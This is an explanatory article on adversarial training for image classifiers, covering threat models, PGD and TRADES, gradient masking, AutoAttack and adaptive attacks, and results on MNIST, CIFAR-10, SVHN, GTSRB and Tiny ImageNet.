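# Robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet: what adversarial training results do and do not establish

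## What robust accuracy is and how adversarial training raises it

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand inputs that someone has altered to make it err. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that reads an image's pixel values and picks one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, well-chosen changes to the pixels could make accurate networks pick the wrong label, even where people could see no difference. Researchers have since tried to train networks to resist such changes, and they report their progress as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack.

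Most of these numbers come from small public datasets, and five recur: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (very small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (digits from photographed house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet (shrunken photographs in 200 classes). The same training procedure can yield a robust accuracy above 90% on one dataset and around 50% on another, and interpreting either number requires knowing what changes the attacker could make to the images.

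### Threat models, norms and radii

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. For an image x that it labels correctly, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model as the set of all valid images within a radius ε of x. Any image in that set that the classifier labels differently is an adversarial example. A full threat model also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, or has to build the attack on another network and hope it transfers.

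Most work measures the attacker's changes to an image in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. Shifting them all by the full amount gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that Croce and Hein used on the same dataset. But an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets the attacker change one pixel value by half its range, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. Each limit allows changes that the other rules out, so robust accuracies in different norms are not directly comparable.

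Papers state the attack radius on different pixel scales, which causes needless confusion. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives it as 0.3 for MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and as 8 for CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. The MNIST radius is therefore 76.5/255 and the CIFAR-10 radius 8/255, or about 0.0314, so the attacker can change each MNIST pixel by nearly ten times as much. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses 0.031 for CIFAR-10, which is 7.9/255 and so a slightly easier test than 8/255. Other radii in use include 0.1 (25.5/255) and 4/255 (0.0157). The radius also has a natural ceiling because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier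 can identify.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy can never exceed it, because an image that the network already gets wrong counts as lost without any attack. Zhang and colleagues write this as an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the network mislabels. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was a WideResNet of depth 34 and width factor 10 (WRN-34-10), trained without extra data. Its accuracy was 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under a 20-step gradient attack at ℓ∞ radius 0.031. The network therefore mislabeled 15.08% of the test images without an attack, and the attack made it mislabel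 another 28.31%.

Reducing natural error can increase robust error, as a toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible. Real images may not have this structure, but the example shows that robustness cannot always be gained without losing natural accuracy.

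All these definitions assume that altering an image doesn't change its correct label, which is not always true. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images they examined, at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, no longer fitted their original labels.

### Why small changes add up

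The easiest case to work through is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to explain how a change too small to see can overturn a decision. Write w for the weights and η for the change to the input. The score then moves by w·η. If no input value may move by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving each one the full ε against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by

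$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attack shifts the score for a CIFAR-10 image by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. Each pixel value contributes only a small part of this shift. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.017. The attack's effect is about 55 times as large because all its changes move the score in the same direction. For a fixed ε, the effect also grows with the number of inputs, provided the mean absolute weight stays the same.

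Goodfellow and colleagues showed this in practice with a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean MNIST images and 99% after they applied the worst-case change at ℓ∞ radius 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they behave almost linearly close to any given image, and that this makes them vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against this. In its experiments, an image and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear piece of the network, and the network was markedly less linear along the direction of attack than along a random one. The conjecture may still be partly right, because the slope need not change much from one piece to the next. The linear sum is safest as an explanation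 of why high-dimensional inputs are a hazard, and is not a full theory of what goes wrong in a deep network.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and trainers use it in place of the error count because an error count has no useful gradient. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside this objective. Over n training images it comes to

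$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ is its correct label, δᵢ is the alteration to that image, which may be no larger than ε, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed alteration that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under the worst alteration. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed alteration fools the network on that image, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one.

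For logistic regression the inner maximum has an exact formula. With labels of +1 and −1, and b for a constant that the classifier adds to its score, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y\,(w\cdot x + b)\right)\right)$$

so adversarial training asks each image to clear the decision boundary by a margin that grows with the weights. The classifier can comply by shrinking weights that it does not need. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights, and note a difference: the adversarial penalty fades once the classifier is right by a wide enough margin, whereas weight decay never lets up.

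A deep network has no such formula. Its inner problem has many local maxima, and in practice an attack only approximates the worst case.

### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It treats the loss as linear around the image and takes the one step that would be optimal if that were true:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

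One backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. FGSM is exact on a linear classifier but can overshoot on a deep network, because the slope at the image is a poor predictor of the slope at the far edge of the allowed region.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer; it descends on the negative loss.) For an ℓ∞ limit it runs like this:

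1. Start at a random point inside the allowed region around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image or left the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

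In symbols, with Π for the pulling back (the projection),

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For an ℓ2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε back to length ε. Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST at radius 0.3, and with 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius, so the attack can get from the image to the edge of the allowed region and still have steps left to search along it.

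Mądry and colleagues checked the approximation by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This was evidence about the networks they tried, and they said it could not exclude rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

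### The training loop

Adversarial training adds one step to ordinary training. The trainer draws a small batch of images and runs an attack on each of them against the network's current weights. The trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce the network's loss on the altered images, paired with their original labels. The altered images are discarded and new ones are generated for the next batch, because images that fooled an earlier version of the network are a poor guide to its current weaknesses.

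It is not obvious that this procedure minimises the min-max objective, because the weights affect the loss directly and also affect which alteration is worst. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies finding the worst alteration, holding it fixed, and following the gradient of the loss at that point. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since common layers are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

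The attack used in training has to be strong enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM on an equal mix of clean and altered images. For a maxout network (an early type of network with piecewise-linear units) on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, as one would expect from the linear sum. But they measured success with the same attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large radii had no robustness to PGD. One-step attacks such as FGSM produce a narrow range of alterations, and a network can learn to handle only those.

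The network also has to be large enough. A boundary has to bend much more to avoid a small box around every point than to separate the points alone, which a simple boundary can do. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify clean images well.

Adversarial training takes much more compute than ordinary training because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times the compute of an ordinary one. Later work on CIFAR-10, including theirs, commonly uses ten steps of size 2/255.

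### TRADES

Plain adversarial training combines the two parts of robust error. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to separate them, so that the person training the model can choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

With two classes, the network outputs one score f(x), and its sign decides the label. An attack that changes x to x′ changes the prediction when f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. A smooth function that is large for negative products and small for positive ones therefore gives an upper bound on boundary error that a trainer can minimise by gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting bound on robust error is as tight as any that must hold for all data distributions and all classifiers. This worst-case result does not show that TRADES is the best method for any particular dataset.

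For more than two classes the objective, with 𝔼 for the average over images, becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty for predicting something different on a nearby image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) and much other work use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this penalty, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Many authors write the weight 1/λ as β.

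The algorithm differs from the PGD loop in a few details. The inner attack perturbs the image to change the network's prediction, regardless of the true label. It cannot start at the clean image, because the penalty is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a little random noise. After the usual PGD steps, training updates the weights to reduce the sum of the two terms. The penalty does not use the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

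The weight 1/λ works as a dial. With a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) on CIFAR-10, no extra data, and a 20-step PGD test at ℓ∞ radius 0.031, Zhang and colleagues got these averages:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The last increase in the trade-off parameter raises robust accuracy by six points and lowers clean accuracy by more than five. On MNIST, with a small convolutional network, no extra data and a 40-step PGD test at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, raising the parameter over its full range, from 0.1 to 5, increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Two methods tested at different settings of such a parameter can look unequal even when they share the same curve of clean against robust accuracy.

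### Upper and lower bounds

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists anywhere in the allowed region. This share usually can't be computed. A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since a better attack might succeed. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can only lower it. For example, the same MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues (two convolutional layers, no extra data, ℓ∞ radius 0.3) kept 93.2% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

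A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no allowed alteration changes the correct label of a given image. Where the proof fails, the image may still be safe, because practical proof methods overestimate what an attacker can do. The share of images with a proof, the certified accuracy, is therefore a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

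The two figures are sometimes close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that others had trained for certification, again at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, and its certified accuracy was 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy is between these two figures, which differ by 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images.

Robust accuracy is rarely reported with a certificate. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certifiable networks could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. Without a certificate, a robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. The worst case is gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples and a fragile network gets a high score.

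### The five datasets

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images | Test images | Usual ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 | no agreed value |
| GTSRB | varies, colour | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | no agreed value |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 (validation) | no agreed value |

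The MNIST counts come from *The MNIST Database*, by the dataset's creators LeCun, Cortes and Burges, and the CIFAR-10 counts come from *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by its creator Krizhevsky. The radii for these two datasets are those at which Croce and Hein tested most published defences. For SVHN, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, authors choose a radius for each paper, so a result can't be interpreted unless its radius is stated.

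The SVHN figures come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The catalogue also lists 531,131 "extra" digits, seven times as many as the training set has, so it matters whether a paper used them.

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that GTSRB has 51,840 images in 43 classes, with 12,630 of them in the test set. That leaves 39,210 for training, but the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has 39,209. The smallest images measure 15 × 15 pixels and the largest, according to the dataset's home page at the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, 250 × 250. They must all be resized for a network with a fixed input size.

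Tiny ImageNet has 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images per class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. The makers released the test images without labels, according to Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet* documentation, so researchers scoring a network themselves have to use the 10,000 validation images.

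## How the choice of attack changes the reported number

A weak attack can leave the upper bound on robust accuracy far too high. The clearest example covers three of the five datasets. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training penalties on logits, the raw class scores that a network converts to probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing penalises a network for giving an image and its attacked version different logits. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to two random unaltered images, which usually show different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

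Clean pairing and squeezing need no attack during training, so they take much less computation than adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues reported, to their surprise, that clean pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. It is hard to see why penalizing a digit classifier for scoring a 3 and a 7 differently should make it harder to fool.

### The same networks under stronger PGD

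In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit-pairing networks against increasingly strong PGD attacks. They trained their own clean-pairing and squeezing networks because the originals were not public, and attacked 1,000 random test images per dataset. All perturbation limits are ℓ∞ radii.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | The same, with many restarts |
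|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial logit pairing, released network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
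| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, with a small convolutional network, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The stronger attack took 200 steps of 50/255, with each step about two thirds of the radius, and the strongest repeated this from 10,000 random starting points. On CIFAR-10 (a 20-layer ResNet) and Tiny ImageNet (a 50-layer ResNet), the default attack took 10 steps of 2/255, the stronger attack took 400 steps of 4/255, and the strongest added 100 restarts.

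The last two columns differ only in the number of restarts. On MNIST, the extra restarts lowered the squeezed network's accuracy by 34 points and the adversarially trained network's by less than five. From the weakest attack to the strongest, the squeezed network's accuracy fell by 65.6 points and the adversarially trained network's by 7.2. Even a 7.2-point drop matters when comparing two training methods that differ by a couple of points.

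Adversarial training did less well on CIFAR-10, where its robust accuracy of 16.0% fell by more than half. The radius there was twice the usual 8/255, so these low figures aren't comparable with ordinary CIFAR-10 results. Under the default attack, squeezing looked better than adversarial training. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, also found that the ranking of defenses changed with the radius and the number of steps.

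Adversarial logit pairing held up better than the two methods that need less computation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with it on clean images kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for adversarial training. On MNIST, adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy in one setting (from 88.2% to 89.9%) and lowered it in another (from 88.0% to 85.7%). Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains came from real robustness or from another obstacle to their attack.

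The Tiny ImageNet figures are not comparable with the others. The attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were untargeted, meaning they were designed to produce any wrong label. Each attack on Tiny ImageNet was designed to produce one wrong label, chosen at random from 199. This is harder, so the model still classifies more images correctly. An untargeted attack of the same strength would probably have reduced robust accuracy to below 3.6%.

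Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommended targeted attacks on ImageNet because mistaking one breed of dog for a similar one means little. Their recommendation was for people demonstrating an attack, and they added that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. Kannan and colleagues cited the recommendation but used targeted attacks to demonstrate a defence.

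### Gradient masking

The squeezed networks had many adversarial examples, but default PGD failed to find them. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around single images along two random directions and found that the penalties had produced surfaces with many local maxima. A PGD run climbs to the nearest maximum and stays there, even if a much higher one lies elsewhere in the allowed region. For some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

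Such gradient masking can arise by accident, as with logit squeezing, or follow directly from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues call the designed variety obfuscated gradients, and they describe three causes, each with a remedy:

- The defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs that step normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For a filter that barely changes the image, the approximation can be to pretend that the filter isn't there.
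- The defence is random, so one gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages gradients over many draws.
- The defence feeds its output back into itself many times, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of another variable that avoids the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, using attacks designed to work around obfuscated gradients. Seven of the defences relied on such gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on them, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.031.

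A tester can often detect masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. It should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class.
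- Random sampling within the radius finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not bring the attacker more success.

The MNIST results show a version of the second sign. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at thousands of random nearby points instead of computing it through the network. SPSA reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 54.1%, 16.5 points below default PGD. It also beat default PGD on the adversarially trained network, but only by 2.3 points, so the size of the gap was more informative than which attack was stronger. SPSA still greatly overestimated the squeezed network's robustness, since PGD with restarts reduced its accuracy to 5.0%. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a network can also be fragile without showing any of the five signs.

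### How AutoAttack works

Much of the trouble with logit pairing came from settings that the tester had to choose. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published guidelines for testing in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, where they observed that others quickly refute most papers that propose a defence. But Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still overestimate robustness. In 2020 they published AutoAttack, which was meant to leave the tester nothing to tune. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

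Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size and keep part of the previous step's direction in each new step. Each run begins with steps of twice the radius, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack searches widely at first and refines its best point later.

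The other change to PGD is in the loss that it climbs. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Write z_y for the correct class's logit, z_i for the logits of the other classes, and p for the corresponding probabilities. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image x is then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When a network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, so every term of the gradient is also close to 0. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it may round the whole gradient to exactly zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow.

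A network's gradient can vanish without the network becoming any more robust. Suppose its three highest logits for an image are 10, 7 and 4, which gives the top class a probability of about 95% and leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, but the top probability rounds to 1 and the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein did the reverse with a published CIFAR-10 network at ℓ∞ radius 0.031. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero and PGD achieved little, but dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

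Their remedy was a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here s₁ and s₃ are the network's highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the closest rival's logit minus the correct class's, so the loss is positive only when the network errs. The denominator cancels any rescaling: logits of 10, 7 and 4 give (7 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and so do 1,000, 700 and 400. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, in which a chosen wrong class t takes the place of the closest rival and the fourth-highest logit, s₄, also enters the denominator:

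$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

Switching to the new DLR loss lowered measured robust accuracy more than choosing the step size automatically did. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, using the version of PGD that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Choosing the step size automatically lowered the average to 54.00%, and also replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

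The remaining two attacks work differently from PGD, so they can succeed where it fails. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and the tester then checks whether that perturbation is within the radius. It uses gradients of the logits rather than of the cross-entropy loss. Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that move the class scores toward a misclassification, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

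AutoAttack runs FAB and the DLR attack once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image. Those nine are all the wrong classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 9 of 42 in GTSRB and 9 of 199 in Tiny ImageNet. Leaving out the rest may matter little, because FAB and the DLR attack target the most likely errors and AutoAttack's other two attacks accept any wrong label. On CIFAR-100, targeting nine of the 99 wrong classes still lowered accuracy more than an untargeted DLR attack with five restarts did, to 28.48% instead of 31.66% for one network at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. But Croce and Hein did not measure whether more targets would lower accuracy further, and they tested neither GTSRB nor Tiny ImageNet.

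### The first large re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic networks, all but one had lower robust accuracy than published, and the exception was 0.03 points higher. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points, and eight of those fell by more than 30. The largest drop was on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, where one network's robust accuracy went from a published 64.25% to 0.00%.

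Networks trained with ordinary adversarial training lost far less accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Zhang and colleagues' WRN-34-10, trained with TRADES, scored 56.61% under 20-step PGD at radius 0.031 and 53.08% under AutoAttack. Older PGD results for such networks are therefore probably a few points too high. Older results for more unusual defences might not be evidence of robustness at all.

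No single attack would have been enough to evaluate every network. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack at radius 8/255 but 0% against the DLR attack. FAB failed on every image for another network, whose activation function keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input switch values on and off, which makes the gradients unreliable. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced that network's accuracy to 20.44% at radius 0.031, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with a published figure of 52.4%.

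The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four, finishing less than 12 points behind the best attack on every network. On MNIST, though, Square Attack did at least as well as the gradient attacks on all nine networks, including adversarially trained ones. By the second of the five signs of gradient masking, this means even good MNIST networks mask their gradients to some degree.

### Where a fixed test fails

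Standard AutoAttack assumes that a network always gives the same output for the same image. Some defences add random noise or random transformations, so an image that fools them once may not fool them again. For these defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every step of PGD and 20 evaluations for every step of Square Attack. They dropped FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. In seven of nine such tests, the adapted version gave an accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure. For one defence, at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

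A defence can also defeat AutoAttack without any randomness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined a recent design that pairs every real class with a "dummy" class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. The network is trained to classify clean images of cats as "cat" and attacked ones as "dummy cat", and at test time both are reported as "cat". AutoAttack alters the image to raise another output's score above the score for "cat". The easiest score to raise is the one for "dummy cat", and when that becomes the highest, the reported label is still correct.

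Yu and colleagues changed the attack's goal. Their attack lowers the scores for "cat" and "dummy cat" together, with more weight on whichever is currently higher, until a different animal or vehicle scores highest. On a ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the best of the three dummy-class defences had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, 32.01% after 100 steps of the new attack, and 29.52% under a longer version. Three steps of the new attack were enough to lower its accuracy more than the full AutoAttack did. The other two defences fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

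An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), is the standard account of how to build one. They defeated all thirteen of the defences they took from leading conferences, although nearly all the original papers had already included adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed.

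Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper and its code for reasons why the original test might have failed. They then wrote a loss that gradient steps could increase, ran the attack, and revised the loss after each failure. The finished attacks used only familiar tools and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Most of the effort went into the loss, because a higher loss has to mean a more successful attack. If it doesn't, even a search that finds the highest loss can fail to find an adversarial example. The dummy classes exploit this weakness, so more steps or restarts would not have solved the problem.

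*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that builds attacks from components of earlier adaptive attacks and searches for the combination that works best against a given defence. This qualifies Tramèr and colleagues' earlier conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. However, the tool can only combine the components it has, and a defence that changes what counts as a successful attack may need one that nobody has written yet.

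Test-time defences, which process the image or adjust the classifier while it is in use, also need testing against attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. *ATAC* (2025) describes a test-time defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and its evaluation includes two such attacks. One alters the image to trigger the defence's own correction step while also raising the loss of the whole system.

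*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a defence that classifies an image partly by the other images in the same batch. It compares each image with a typical example of every class, and it builds these examples partly from the current batch. An early version relied on the batch alone, and its apparent robustness turned out to be gradient masking. For the final version, Wang attacked the network's original classifier and a smoothed copy of the new one, then added Square Attack. The design improved on four published CIFAR-10 networks by 1.6 to 5.6 points at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Part of that gain could disappear under a better attack, because the new design was tested with a newly invented attack and the original networks with a well-tried one.

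### Cheaper tests

Running all of AutoAttack on every test image takes a lot of computing, so researchers often run a reduced version. Wang used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, ran 40 steps instead of 100, and left out the FAB attack. The robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than the same networks' scores on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses the full test.

Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that survive a shorter attack. The choice of test images may also have contributed. At an accuracy near 70%, the result on a random sample of 2,500 of the 10,000 test images can by chance differ from the full result by about 1.6 points, and an easier sample would raise the measured accuracy of every network. This affects comparisons within the paper less, because all the networks were tested on the same images. Differences of a point or two between Wang's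 figures and someone else's full AutoAttack result would be unreliable.

Half a point is still very small compared with the 65.6-point gap between the weakest and strongest attacks on the squeezed MNIST network. Shortcuts in testing seem to do little harm when a network doesn't mask its gradients. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet networks using only FGSM and PGD, and a check against AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. However, it compared broad families of networks, few of which were built to resist attack. A new defence that claims to beat the previous best by a point needs at least the full test.

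### Certified and attacked accuracy on the same network

A stronger attack might lower a reported robust accuracy further, and only a proof can limit by how much. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for the same networks on three of the datasets. It uses a seven-layer convolutional network throughout, trained in two ways.

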